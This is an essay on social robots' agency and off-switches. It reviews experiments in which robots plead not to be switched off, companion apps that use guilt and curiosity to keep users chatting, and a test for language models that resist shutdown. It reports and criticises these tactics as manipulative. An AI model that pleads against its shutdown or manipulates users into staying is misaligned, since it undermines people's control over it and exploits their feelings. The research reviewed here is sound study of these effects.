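# Respecting the Agency of Social Robots That Can Be Switched Off

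## The question and the terms it needs

A social robot is a physical robot that interacts with people through social signals such as speech, gaze and gesture. Schools, hospitals and care homes use social robots, and a growing number are in private homes, where their makers hope owners will treat them as companions. People can switch them off, like other powered machines.

In *Aliveness and the Off-switch in Human-Robot Relations* (2018), the communication scholar Eleanor Sandry asked whether people can usefully recognise and respect a robot's agency while being reminded that even the most personable robot has an off-switch.

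Respect matters here because people and robots work in teams. A robot may have abilities that no human has, and Sandry argues that people get the most from these by working with the robot instead of steering it like a tool. They may also have to help it with things they do better. People also need to remember that a robot can be switched off, because machines need rebooting, repair and replacement, and switching one off usually does no lasting damage. Someone who forgets this may hesitate when hesitation is dangerous. Doing both is hard in practice because the designs that make the best partners also tend to seem the most alive. Sandry thinks people can do both, as long as the robot makes clear that it is a machine.

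"Robot" has no agreed definition. According to Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, it usually means a machine that has a body and performs some task, using sensors to take in information about its surroundings and actuators, such as motors, to respond. A robot vacuum cleaner fits this definition. A social robot is also designed to interact with people in an interpersonal way. It need not look human; Paro, a well-known example, looks like a baby seal.

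Three robots on sale in 2026 show the range. Casio's Moflin is a furry, palm-sized robot that wriggles and squeaks when someone strokes it. It has sold more than 20,000 units since November 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Casio's AI pet robot Moflin gets new pink colour*. EMO, a $279 desktop robot on two short legs, recognises up to ten people and answers in bleeps, according to BGR's *4 Robot Companions That High-Tech Pet Lovers Need To See*. The Enabot EBO Air 2 Plus drives itself around the house, answers questions and tells stories; in *I gifted my dog an AI robot best friend*, Hopes describes buying one for a dog, which took a while to get used to it.

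Moflin's sales page is a small example of Sandry's problem. Casio advertises the robot as having "emotions like a living creature", but explains in the Q&A further down that Moflin has no actual human-like emotions and that AI simulates the expressions.

### Three senses of agency

People use "agency" to mean at least three things: acting on the world, taking part in a social exchange, and bearing moral responsibility. A robot can have one of these without the others.

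The simplest sense of agency is acting on the world. A robot vacuum cleaner does this when it detects a chair leg, picks a way around it and cleans the floor, a task it shares with the household. None of this requires consciousness. In *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, Jackson and Williams use a stricter test from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. An agent must be interactive (it and its surroundings act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without a direct prompt from outside) and adaptable (interaction can change its rules for moving between states, so that it learns, at least in a loose sense).

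Whether a robot passes this test depends on what someone can observe about it. Jackson and Williams call such a set of observables a level of abstraction. An ordinary user who sees the robot move, hears it speak, and notices that it behaves differently after a week finds all three properties. A developer who knows the code sees fixed rules updating stored data, so at that level the robot is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. Their example is SnackBot, which delivered snacks in a workplace for months. It moved under its own control, but a human operator chose its destinations and picked its lines from prepared scripts. SnackBot was a social agent for the person ordering a snack but not for its developers, although for them the whole system, including the operator, might have been one.

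The plainer sense of agency also applies from the developer's viewpoint, since the developer also has to admit that the vacuum cleaner went round the chair. This sense is enough for respect, if respect means taking account of what a robot does and can do when deciding how to act with it. The claim that the robot is owed something needs a separate argument. The levels also help with the second half of Sandry's question, because reminding users of the off-switch moves them some way towards the developer's view. Jackson and Williams leave for future experiments whether this would change how much of an agent users take the robot to be.

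For taking part in a social exchange, they borrow the idea of "face" from the politeness theory of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. Face is the public self-image that people want to protect. It has a positive side, the wish for approval, and a negative side, the wish to be free from imposition. An action is social if it threatens or affirms somebody's face. When SnackBot complimented a customer's choice of snack, it affirmed positive face; when it asked people to move out of its way, it threatened negative face. Brown and Levinson wrote the weight of such a threat as a sum:

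W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

D is the social distance between speaker S and hearer H, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act is in that culture and situation. A request to a boss therefore weighs more than the same request to a friend. Jackson and Williams concede that nobody can put exact numbers on these quantities, but under the formula, an act is social because of how it affects the person addressed.

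Jackson and Williams's definition also leaves out the speaker's internal states. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi held that an action is social only if the actor has goals and beliefs about its effects. Jackson and Williams reply that a user cannot observe a robot's goals, and that Castelfranchi's rule would exclude dialogue systems that represent no goals explicitly but whose words plainly have social effects. Their definition is more usable for describing an exchange between a person and a robot, but under it, calling a robot a "social agent" implies nothing about whether it has a mind.

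Moral responsibility means being a proper target of blame or praise, and Jackson and Williams distinguish it from agency. Nyholm et al. give a case, adapted from the computer scientist Yorick Wilks, of agency without moral responsibility. A care robot advises an elderly woman on what to wear, gets the weather wrong, and she falls ill. The family complains to the company, which points to small print denying all blame. The robot affected the world and took part in a conversation, but blaming it doesn't help the family. Nyholm et al. see a choice between rethinking responsibility to include artificial agents and limiting the roles robots may take on.

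Floridi and Sanders call any agent that can do good or harm a "moral agent". A self-driving car may be a moral agent in this sense, but that does not make it blameworthy.

### Moral patients

A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient, though nobody holds it responsible for anything. A self-driving car, by contrast, has considerable agency in the sense of acting on the world, since it can detect a pedestrian, brake and perhaps save a life. But someone who scratches its paint wrongs the owner, and there is no reason to think they also wrong the car. The philosopher Vincent Müller, whom Nyholm et al. cite, takes the same view of social robots, arguing that they can no more be wronged than a pencil or a toaster.

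Jackson and Williams find that whether a robot seems able to suffer harm also depends on the observer's viewpoint. To a user, a robot that protests when hit looks like something that can suffer harm. Someone who knows more about the robot knows that current robots feel no pain or real fear and lack the drive for self-preservation that most living things have.

Other philosophers are more willing to grant robots moral status, and Nyholm et al. sort their reasons into four kinds: a robot might count morally because it really has feelings or reason, because it consistently behaves as though it had them, because of what our treatment of it represents, or because people relate to it as a member of the moral community. These views differ seriously, but on none of them is it enough that a machine senses and acts. If it were, a robot vacuum cleaner would already be a moral patient. We can therefore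 respect what a robot can do without deciding whether it has moral status.

### Why robots seem alive

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. A child anthropomorphizes her teddy bear when she says it is sad, and adults do the same when they see social meaning in the movements of geometric shapes on a screen. Nyholm et al. report a long-standing debate over whether this tendency is a mistake to correct or something designers can use. It can be harmless, but it becomes over-attribution of mind when someone credits a robot with feelings, wishes or understanding that the evidence does not support.

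Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed the media equation, a claim about how people behave, which is that they apply social rules to media and machines much as they do to people. Jackson and Williams trace the idea in their own field to work that Nass and colleagues published in 1994, which found that people treat computers as social actors, for example by being polite to them, even though they know computers have no feelings. A person who thanks a robot may therefore hold no false belief about it, so politeness alone is poor evidence of over-attribution.

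Animacy is how alive a thing seems to an observer, and designers can raise it. Ichikawa Erina, who conceived the robot Moflin at Casio, made it move smoothly but erratically, like an animal, and added breathing movements to make it more lifelike, according to *Adorable, Approachable Androids?*, a feature on the Japanese site Nippon.com.

The most familiar measure of animacy is the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) introduced in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* so that researchers could compare results across studies. Each item is a five-point scale between two opposites, and the animacy score is the average of the animacy items. In some studies, participants do not see the robot in person. For *MOFU* (2025), Japanese speakers filled in the animacy items after watching 20-second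 videos of a fluffy robot that could turn, swell and shrink.

The averages need careful reading. In *How Can I Assist You Today?* (2024), people rated Nao, a small humanoid robot, and Jack, a virtual human on a screen. Nao came out ahead on animacy, with 3.9 against 3.44. The individual items tell a different story:

| Pair of opposites (1 to 5) | Nao, robot | Jack, virtual human |
|---|---|---|
| Dead / alive | 3.6 | 3.7 |
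| Stagnant / lively | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Mechanical / organic | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Inert / interactive | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Apathetic / responsive | 4.5 | 3.7 |

The robot scored slightly lower on "alive" and "organic". Its lead comes mostly from "interactive" and "responsive", and a robot that answers people is both. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent a set of items is, was only 0.30 for Nao's animacy items. The usual minimum is about 0.7, and an earlier review had found 0.70 to 0.76. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), from a university catalogue of such instruments, also notes that the scale's development included no test of its factor structure, which would show whether the items measure one thing or several. A high animacy score can therefore mean that people noticed what the robot does, and does not establish that they believe there is somebody inside.

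### What "off" can mean

When Sandry writes that a robot can be switched off without lasting damage, she means the ordinary case, in which the robot keeps its memory and starts again later. But "switched off" can also describe events with very different consequences.

| Kind of "off" | What happens | What is lost | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The robot stops moving or talking but stays powered | A moment of activity | Yes, at once |
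| Power-down | The power goes off and the memory stays | Activity until the restart | Yes, by turning it on |
| Erasure | Someone permanently deletes its memory or learned personality | What it had learned about its users, and the habits built on that | No; the body works, but starts afresh |
| Service closure | The company ends the remote services that the robot needs | Whatever depended on them, perhaps all conversation | Rarely by the owner; someone has to restore or replace the services |
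| Destruction | The body is beyond repair | The body, and any memory stored only there | Not for the body; a backup may run in a new one |

Suppose a talking home robot is telling a six-year-old a story on a hot afternoon, and it starts to overheat. (Casio's Moflin robot, for example, has an operating range of 5 to 35°C, which a hot day can exceed.) A parent reaches for the switch. Should anything make the parent hesitate?

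If "off" means a pause, hardly anything is at stake, but a pause may not be enough, because the robot's processor keeps producing heat while the robot stands still. Powering the robot down stops this, so the parent can go ahead. Respect for the robot's agency still has some bearing on how the parent does it. The robot is halfway through an exchange, so if the temperature allows, it makes sense to let it finish its sentence and announce a break, for the child's benefit. If the child asks whether the robot is in pain, the parent can truthfully answer that it measures heat and feels nothing, and that it will be the same when it comes back on.

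Erasing the robot's memory would not cool it. But suppose the heat has damaged the robot and a technician can repair it only by wiping its memory. It would come home with the same voice but no record of the child's name. In this case the parent does have a reason to wait. The parent should look for a backup before agreeing to the repair, and should not promise the child the same robot. Moflin's data stay on the robot unless the owner chooses to upload them through an app, so a backup exists only if the owner has already made one. Casio says that uploaded data can help to restore the robot after a fault.

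A parent can't prevent a company from closing its service. If the stories came from the company's server and the company shuts that server down that week, the robot will cool and start up normally but have no stories to tell. The parent would have needed to ask about this before buying the robot.

If the robot's battery catches fire, the parent should take the child outside and leave the robot. Sandry considers a house fire, and doubts whether owners under stress would remember that the robot's personality is probably safe in cloud storage. They should leave the robot behind even if there is no backup.

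## Robots that ask not to be switched off: the iCat and Nao experiments

A parent can easily decide to switch off an overheating robot if the robot says nothing about it. If the robot says it is afraid of the dark and asks to stay on, the decision becomes harder, even though the heat and the risk are the same. In laboratory experiments, people take longer to switch off a robot that makes this kind of plea, and some never do.

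Researchers in the Netherlands, Germany and Hungary have each run experiments in which a small talking robot asks not to be switched off. This plea is relevant to both halves of Sandry's question, because it makes the robot seem most like a partner when the person needs to remember that it is a machine.

### The iCat and the dial

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) used the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot from Philips Research. Motors move its eyebrows, eyelids, mouth and head, so it can look happy, surprised, angry or sad. Each participant teamed up with the iCat for eight minutes to play Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden combination of colours. The game ran on a laptop, and the iCat suggested colours, lighting up its ears in the colour it was naming.

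The researchers varied the iCat's intelligence and agreeableness. They varied its intelligence by changing the quality of its suggestions, which came from a solver program at a high or low setting. An agreeable iCat asked kindly whether it could make a suggestion, while a disagreeable one insisted that it was its turn. Each participant met only one of the four combinations.

Participants had read in their instructions that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, the experimenter told them by walkie-talkie from another room to switch it off. The iCat immediately began to beg, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?"

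The off-switch was a dial that turned through 300 degrees. As a participant turned it towards "off", the iCat's speech slowed in proportion, and turning it back sped the speech up again. Bartneck and colleagues compare this to the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL sings more and more slowly as an astronaut pulls out its memory. Nobody urged the participants on, and they were free to leave the robot running. (Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* later reported that a scientist forced them to switch it off, which does not match the original paper.)

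All of them switched it off. How long they took depended on which iCat they had played with:

| Average time to switch off | Disagreeable iCat | Agreeable iCat |
|---|---|---|
| Unintelligent suggestions | 11.8 seconds (11 people) | 17.7 seconds (11 people) |
| Intelligent suggestions | 15.3 seconds (8 people) | 34.5 seconds (8 people) |

Both traits had a statistically significant effect, though the effect was clearer for agreeableness (F(1,34) = 6.52, p = .015) than for intelligence (F(1,34) = 4.21, p = .048). The interaction between the traits was not significant, so the data do not establish that they reinforce each other, even though the 34.5 seconds stands out in the table.

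The groups were small. Forty-nine people took part, most of them connected with Eindhoven University of Technology. A software fault gave the first seven the same puzzle repeatedly, and four more sessions had other problems, which left 38 people to analyse. The group that averaged 34.5 seconds had eight people and a standard deviation of 23 seconds, so the 95% confidence interval for its mean is roughly 15 to 54 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results "with great care".

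The iCat experiment measured hesitation from the experimenter's order until the dial reached "off", so it includes the time participants spent listening to the robot beg. Because every iCat begged, the experiment can show that a pleading robot's manners and competence affect the delay, but not what the plea itself added. Most of the delay came before participants started turning the dial. The turn itself took between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds on average, depending on the group, so they can hardly have heard the voice slow down.

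Bartneck and colleagues take the hesitation as a sign that people see the robot as somewhat alive. They argue that people tend to repay those who help them, including computers. But sparing the robot repays it only if switching it off would be bad for it, and that is possible only if the robot is somewhat alive.

Hesitation is weak evidence that participants saw the robot as alive. The instructions said that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever, so participants may have hesitated because they regretted destroying something that worked well, even if they didn't think it was alive. The researchers also had no separate rating of aliveness to compare with the hesitation times. Participants took longer to switch off the intelligent iCat even though they enjoyed playing with it less than with the unintelligent one (average ratings of about 4.4 against 5.3).

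### Nao with and without a plea

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, used Nao, a small humanoid robot, and added the silent robot that the iCat experiment lacked. They could analyse data from 85 of the 89 participants. The average age was just under 23, and all but three were students.

The participants believed they were helping to test a new algorithm. For about ten minutes they planned a week of activities with Nao and then answered its either-or questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. About half met a friendly Nao, which joked and talked about itself. If someone chose pizza, it claimed it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. The others met a functional Nao, which was polite and kept to the task, so it simply noted the choice and moved on.

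Then a voice from a loudspeaker said that the computer needed time to save the data and that "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." With about half the participants in each group, Nao cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not brighten up again. With the rest, it stayed silent. The experimenter had earlier shown everyone the button in passing, along with some other functions. Nobody mentioned erasing a memory, so this was an ordinary power-down.

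Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). Friendly conversation had no significant effect on the choice (p = .24) and did not significantly strengthen the plea's effect. But only 14 people in total left the robot on, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of friendliness.

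For those who did switch Nao off, Horstmann and colleagues measured the time from the end of the plea, or of the announcement if Nao stayed silent, to the first push of the button:

| Average time to first push | Nao silent | Nao pleaded |
|---|---|---|
| After friendly conversation | 5.05 seconds | 6.19 seconds |
| After functional conversation | 4.28 seconds | 14.36 seconds |

The robot's plea not to be switched off more than tripled the wait for people who had met the functional Nao, but hardly delayed those who had met the friendly one. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that people would wait longest when a friendly robot pleaded, since it would have seemed like somebody from the start.

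Their explanation is that people needed time to make sense of the functional Nao's plea because it contradicted what they had just learned about the robot. For ten minutes it had behaved like a machine for filling in schedules, and then it suddenly seemed to have feelings and a will. People who had heard the friendly Nao look forward to its birthday were already used to that kind of talk. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) suggested other explanations, for instance that smiley, talkative robots are annoying, or that people disliked the obvious emotional engineering. Annoyance fits the data badly, because participants liked the friendly Nao better. Dislike of the engineering is harder to rule out, since someone can like a robot and still be put off by its plea.

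The 14.36-second average also has a standard deviation of 15.39 seconds. Waiting times cannot be negative, so a spread that wide means that a few people waited very long and raised the average. The averages leave out everyone who never tried to switch Nao off. If the friendly Nao's plea persuaded the most hesitant people to leave it on, leaving them out would lower the average wait for that group.

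People who had met the friendly Nao liked it more, and this liking in turn led them to report more stress after switching it off. The effect was small, about 0.08 points on a four-point anxiety scale. Liking did not explain how long people waited. A robot's friendliness may therefore make users feel worse even when it does not delay them in switching it off.

The plea also had little effect on people with strongly negative attitudes towards robots or little affinity for technology, who took about the same time to switch Nao off whatever it had said. The delays came mostly from people with positive attitudes towards robots, who are presumably also the most likely to buy one.

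### When a person has already given the order

Horstmann's participants only had permission to switch Nao off, whereas those in the Hungarian experiment were instructed to do it. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 students before the session to switch Nao off once the task was done. Of the students, 76 were women, the average age was 21, and none had dealt with a humanoid robot before. As each student went to turn it off, Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

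Seventy-one participants switched the robot off and 35 (33%) did not. That share is close to the 30% in the German experiment, even though here the robot's request conflicted with a person's.

Őrsi and colleagues counted a participant as leaving Nao on if they said they did not want to turn it off or did not know what to do, so the 33% who left it on did not necessarily defy the experimenter. The experimenter sat behind a partition in the same room and assured anyone who was unsure that switching Nao off was safe and would not harm it. Asking the person in charge is a sensible response to an odd event in a laboratory. The plea stopped a third of the students from simply carrying on, but it is unknown how many would have refused a repeated instruction, and the number is probably smaller.

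The experiment's main purpose was to test interdependence, the degree to which the person and the robot relied on each other. The students worked with Nao in one of three ways. Some were its equals, so the student and Nao each had to cross a board of landscape tiles, and each allowed or forbade the other's steps. Some supervised Nao, so only Nao moved and only the student gave permission. The rest just described to Nao a route through an imaginary landscape.

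Őrsi and colleagues expected the equals to give in more often than the supervisors, but they did not find this. The share who left Nao on was 34% among the equals, 29% among the supervisors and 36% among those who only talked, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance (p = .78). The sample was barely large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so a small one remains possible. The researchers assigned these roles and did not check how dependent on Nao the students felt.

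The roles did affect timing. Supervisors who refused the request did so quickly, while those who went along with it took especially long. The gap was narrower in the other two groups. Őrsi and colleagues think someone who has spent the session giving a robot permission finds overruling it natural and obeying it strange. This is plausible, but only ten supervisors left Nao on, and the experimenter timed everyone with a stopwatch.

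*Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (Őrsi, 2024), a summary of a doctoral thesis, reports average pauses from 8.76 seconds in the fastest group to 45.2 seconds in the slowest. Őrsi compares the 45.2 seconds with the longest average in the German experiment, 14.36 seconds, and concludes that working interdependently with a robot makes its plea more distracting. But the comparison is unfair because the Hungarian times include people who left the robot on, who were the slower participants, while Horstmann and colleagues excluded such people.

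The evidence on attitudes is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that positive attitudes made people more likely to leave Nao on, but a direct comparison found no significant difference in negative attitudes between those who switched it off and those who did not (p = .39). The effect appears only in a regression model that weighs several factors together, and the researchers arrived at that model after trying a number of variants. In it, each additional point of negative attitude multiplied the odds of switching Nao off by 1.67. The model as a whole explained about a tenth of the variation.

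In the same regression, tension over Nao's request and discomfort during the session were both associated with leaving it on, so the people who left it on were not simply those who enjoyed its company. But participants filled in the questionnaire after deciding, so the decision may have caused the tension.

### What a pause can mean

How long a person hesitates before switching off a robot does not show why they hesitated. Someone who waits ten seconds while the robot pleads may believe that it is frightened, but they may also be startled, curious about what it will say next, worried about breaking it, or waiting for a polite moment to interrupt.

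Asking people to explain their actions helps a little. Horstmann and colleagues published the reasons given by the 14 people who left Nao on, some of whom gave more than one. Őrsi and colleagues interviewed all 106 students about the whole session and counted the feelings they expressed.

| Possible cause of the delay | Horstmann and colleagues: 14 people who left Nao on | Őrsi and colleagues: all 106 students |
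|---|---|---|
| Crediting the robot with feelings or a will | 8 felt sorry for it; 6 did not want to act against its will | Not counted separately; 10 dismissed it, for instance as "just a robot" |
| Surprise | 1 | 51 |
| Curiosity | 2 wondered whether it would go on interacting | 20 were curious or enthusiastic |
| Fear of making a mistake | 2 | 6 |
| Politeness | Not a category | Not a category |

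The reasons participants gave in the German study may not explain its hesitation times, because the reasons come from people who left Nao on and the times come from people who switched it off. If someone waited twenty seconds before pressing the button, the average includes that time, but the paper does not include their explanation.

Still, the reasons people gave are the best evidence that some of them over-attributed a mind to the robot. Eight people, nearly a fifth of those who heard the plea, said that they pitied Nao because of the fear it had described. One explained that "as a good human" you do not want to put anyone in a position to experience fear. Another would have felt guilty about acting against Nao's will. These people may have known that Nao has no feelings, but they went beyond good manners by giving its feelings as their reason for acting.

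A much larger study supports the idea that belief in minds plays a part, though a small one. In *When a feature becomes a bug*, Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026) gave 519 people an online story about a home robot with a manufacturing defect. Because the defect might endanger the household, the manufacturer wants the owner to reset the robot, which would delete all its memories. The robot begs the owner not to and appeals to their shared history. Participants saw a picture of the robot's face and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to deactivate it.

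They also filled in a questionnaire on how readily they ascribe mental states to things, such as whether the ocean has consciousness. Those who scored high were less willing to deactivate the robot, but the trait explained only about 4% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors. How human the face looked made no significant difference. Empathy did not predict the decision, although more empathetic people expected to feel worse about it. This resembles the German finding on stress, where discomfort also did not correspond to the decision. Most people were willing to deactivate the robot, with an average willingness of a little over 8, inferred from the sums of squares in the paper. However, they were rating a story, with no talking robot in front of them.

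Politeness is harder to see in these experiments because nobody measured it. The media equation predicts it, since people follow social rules even with machines they know are machines. In IEEE Spectrum's *Good News*, an article about the iCat experiment, the writer admits to talking to robots and feeling bad when they get stuck, while knowing that they are "all just running code". A person like this might let the iCat finish its sentence before turning the dial. That alone could account for several seconds of the measured hesitation, because the clock ran during the iCat's plea.

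Surprise fits the German timing better than any other explanation. People hesitated longest when the functional Nao pleaded, which was when they least expected it. If belief in a mind had caused the delay, the friendly Nao should have delayed them longest, since it had spent ten minutes talking about its tastes and experiences. About half of the Hungarian students also mentioned surprise. But Horstmann and colleagues compared the plea only with silence. A functional robot that suddenly recited a poem might have stopped people for just as long. Testing such an irrelevant outburst would show how much of the delay is due to what the plea says.

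Curiosity may explain some of the longest waits. In the German experiment, people with a high affinity for technology were slower to switch off a pleading Nao, and Horstmann and colleagues suspect they were fascinated and wanted to see what it would do next. Someone who waits for that reason is treating the robot as an interesting machine rather than believing it is afraid.

Nao's power button gave participants a reason to fear doing something wrong. A short press makes the robot give a status report, and only a long press shuts it down. Thirty-five of the German participants needed more than one attempt, and eleven needed the experimenter's help. Timing stopped at the first push, so repeated attempts did not lengthen the recorded times, but uncertainty beforehand may have. The wording of the offer was also unclear. When participants were asked whether it had sounded like a request or a free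 choice, their average answer was almost exactly in the middle, and three of those who left Nao on said simply that they had a choice.

How long people hesitate is therefore a reasonable measure of how much a robot's behaviour interferes with switching it off, but a poor measure of how alive the robot seems. For safety, the interference may be all that matters. Őrsi points out that some people work with robots on tasks where a pause of several seconds is dangerous, whatever the reason.

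It is also uncertain how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Nearly all the participants were young and most were students, with many of the Germans studying technical subjects. They had spent only minutes with the robot, knew that somebody might be watching, and would never have to live with it. Someone who had owned the robot for years might be more attached to it, or might have stopped noticing a plea they heard every evening. Bartneck and colleagues wanted the experiment repeated in an Asian country because they thought Buddhist tradition distinguishes less sharply between living and lifeless things.

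In all three experiments, a hidden person ran the robot. At Eindhoven, the operator followed a protocol that fixed the iCat's action for each situation. In Germany, the experimenter picked Nao's replies from a script, and in Hungary, the experimenter controlled the robot from a laptop behind the partition. This kept the conditions the same for everyone, but it also meant that participants responded to a robot that seemed to follow a conversation better than it could have by itself.

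### Pleas that a language model writes

A robot that runs a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can hold a conversation without a hidden operator. It could also tailor a plea to its owner, mentioning last week's birthday or the owner's loneliness. The closest evidence on how people respond comes from companion apps, which are chatbots marketed as friends or partners. The comparison is only partial because users of these apps are leaving a conversation rather than switching off a robot.

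De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how AI companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, chat briefly with characters on six apps, and then say it was leaving. On five of the apps, the characters tried to keep the user there in 37% of their replies to the goodbye. They complained that the user was going too soon, hinted at a secret, or said they would suffer. This never happened on the sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish.

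They then tested such replies on 1,161 people. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on the language model GPT-4, said goodbye, and received one of six responses. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a plain farewell and 42 seconds after "Please don't leave, I need you!" The most effective response did not appeal to feelings. The companion said it wanted to say one more thing before the user left, and people stayed for 98 seconds.

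Guilt did not explain any of these effects. Curiosity explained the success of the "one more thing" line, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other lines. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. About 43% of the users replied politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One user told the needy companion, "you're going to stop existing lol".

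These results are a further reason not to treat a delay as proof of sympathy. A line can keep someone in the conversation because it intrigues or irritates them. But De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually needs a closer relationship than a single chat can build, and a robot that has lived with a family for a year might well make them feel guilty.

The apps' replies appeared after only four exchanges, so users did not have to grow attached to a character before it tried to keep them from leaving. The companies behind such apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, and gain when users stay longer. But these replies may later drive users away. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the farewells and imagined that they were using the app. Those who read the needy one were much more inclined to give the app up (70 on a 100-point scale, against 46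 for a neutral farewell). The "one more thing" line had no such effect. Since that line was also more effective at keeping users, a company that only watched for complaints would learn to keep it and drop the needy farewell.

Developers can test a language model for pleading before they put it into a robot. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes such a test, with prompts that tell a model somebody is about to shut it down or ask it to confirm that it has no objection. A response counts as resistance if the model argues for its continued operation, bargains, or tries to make the user feel guilty. Ordinary thanks, farewells and words of comfort do not count. A robot's maker could use the same distinction and still let the robot say a warm goodbye.

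### Whether a scripted plea manipulates people

There is a strong case that Nao's plea is manipulative. Nao feels no fear when it says that it is afraid of the dark, and whoever wrote the words knows this. The writer chose them because they move people, through habits that people have learned from dealing with each other. The words give the listener no information about whether the robot should stay on, and Nao says them just as a person is trying to control a machine for which they are responsible.

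*Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023) calls designs like this "social dark patterns". They use social cues to produce an emotion or a false idea of what a system can do, and so steer people towards ends they do not know about or have not agreed to. A robot's plea to stay on fits this definition if the maker wants longer use and the owner wants to stop for the night. Researchers reveal the trick after an experiment, as Horstmann and colleagues did, but someone who buys a robot may never get such an explanation.

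*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) describes another experiment with Nao, in which the robot tried to influence people who were guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar. In one version it said that its computer vision system had counted the beans, and in another it said that it would be happy if the person used its guess. The emotional appeal was significantly more persuasive, although it gave people no reason to think the guess was accurate.

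A robot's plea can manipulate people without giving them a false belief. For many adults, a pleading robot is probably no more deceptive than a puppet. But the companion app users who wrote back politely while insisting that they were leaving had mostly not changed their minds about anything, and the app still delayed them. Other users may be easier to mislead. Őrsi worries that people with limited mental capacity, with whom many social robots work, might listen to the robot instead of the professionals around them.

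Horstmann thinks people will eventually have to get used to such reactions, according to an interview with The Verge cited in The Jakarta Post's *It's harder to turn off robot begging for its life* (2018). They may, and the weak effect of the friendly Nao's plea suggests that even ten minutes of emotional talk makes such a plea somewhat less shocking. But a future owner would also like the friendly Nao more and find switching it off more stressful, so getting used to the talk has a drawback. A maker who wants people to keep interacting with a robot can also write new pleas to replace the ones they have got used to.

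A better defence of pleas is that a robot sometimes has a good reason to object, and emotional language gets attention quickly. The robot may be halfway through saving a recording, or holding something that will fall. If its designer is so afraid of manipulating people that it never objects, its user will be less well informed. Emotional requests can also strengthen a relationship. *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 100 children, who trusted a robot more when it asked for help with a problem than when it only mentioned the problem. They also felt closer to an emotional robot if it asked for help.

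This justifies objections but not invented fear. Suppose a home robot says, "I'm still saving today's photos. Can you wait ten seconds?" If that is true, the owner learns what the robot is doing and can decide whether the photos are worth the wait. Pausing then respects the robot's agency as Sandry understands it, and the owner can take the request seriously without believing that the robot minds. "I'm afraid of the dark" gives the owner no such information. In 2018, Bartneck made a similar distinction when Popular Science asked about the experiments, saying that people should respect their creations but that "the robots of today do not care".

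A defender of emotional pleas could argue that a plain sentence might not stop anyone in time. The experiments leave this open, because Horstmann and colleagues compared a frightened Nao with a silent one, and in the other two experiments every robot pleaded. Testing a third Nao that calmly gave a true reason for waiting would help settle the question. If people waited just as long for that Nao, the fear would add only pressure. If they switched it off anyway, designers would face a dilemma in the few cases where waiting protects someone, such as when a robot is holding up a patient, but not when it is telling bedtime stories.

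## Robovie put in a closet: what, if anything, a robot is owed

The iCat and Nao experimenters recorded what people did when a robot begged to stay on, but did not ask whether people thought its complaint was fair. Researchers in Seattle asked 90 children that question just after the children had watched an adult shut a protesting robot in a closet. Most of the children thought the adult had treated the robot wrongly, but few objected to people owning it. Philosophers disagree much more sharply about such cases, and some think people owe a robot nothing.

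### The closet experiment

WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie* traces the idea to a film in which a robot ends up in a closet. The psychologist Rachel Severson watched it with her lab mates, and they wondered whether a robot was more like a broom, which nobody minds putting in a closet, or a person. In 2007 they staged the scene for children.

*Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports a study of 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15, with 15 boys and 15 girls at each age. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot with two arms and a wheeled base. Robovie greeted the child by name, shook hands, talked about the coral in an aquarium and asked for help with a ball that was in its way. It complimented the child on their "orange" shoes, which were not orange, and apologised for not seeing colours well. After a round of I Spy, it asked for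 a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one.

During the next round, while Robovie was guessing, a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet, saying, "We aren't in need of you anymore." Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that it did matter and that the remark hurt its feelings. At the closet door, Robovie said it was scared because it was dark in there and it would be all by itself, but the experimenter put it in anyway.

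A hidden operator controlled Robovie throughout, as in the iCat and Nao experiments. Straight afterwards, the first experimenter interviewed each child for 50 minutes.

| Children who said that... | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
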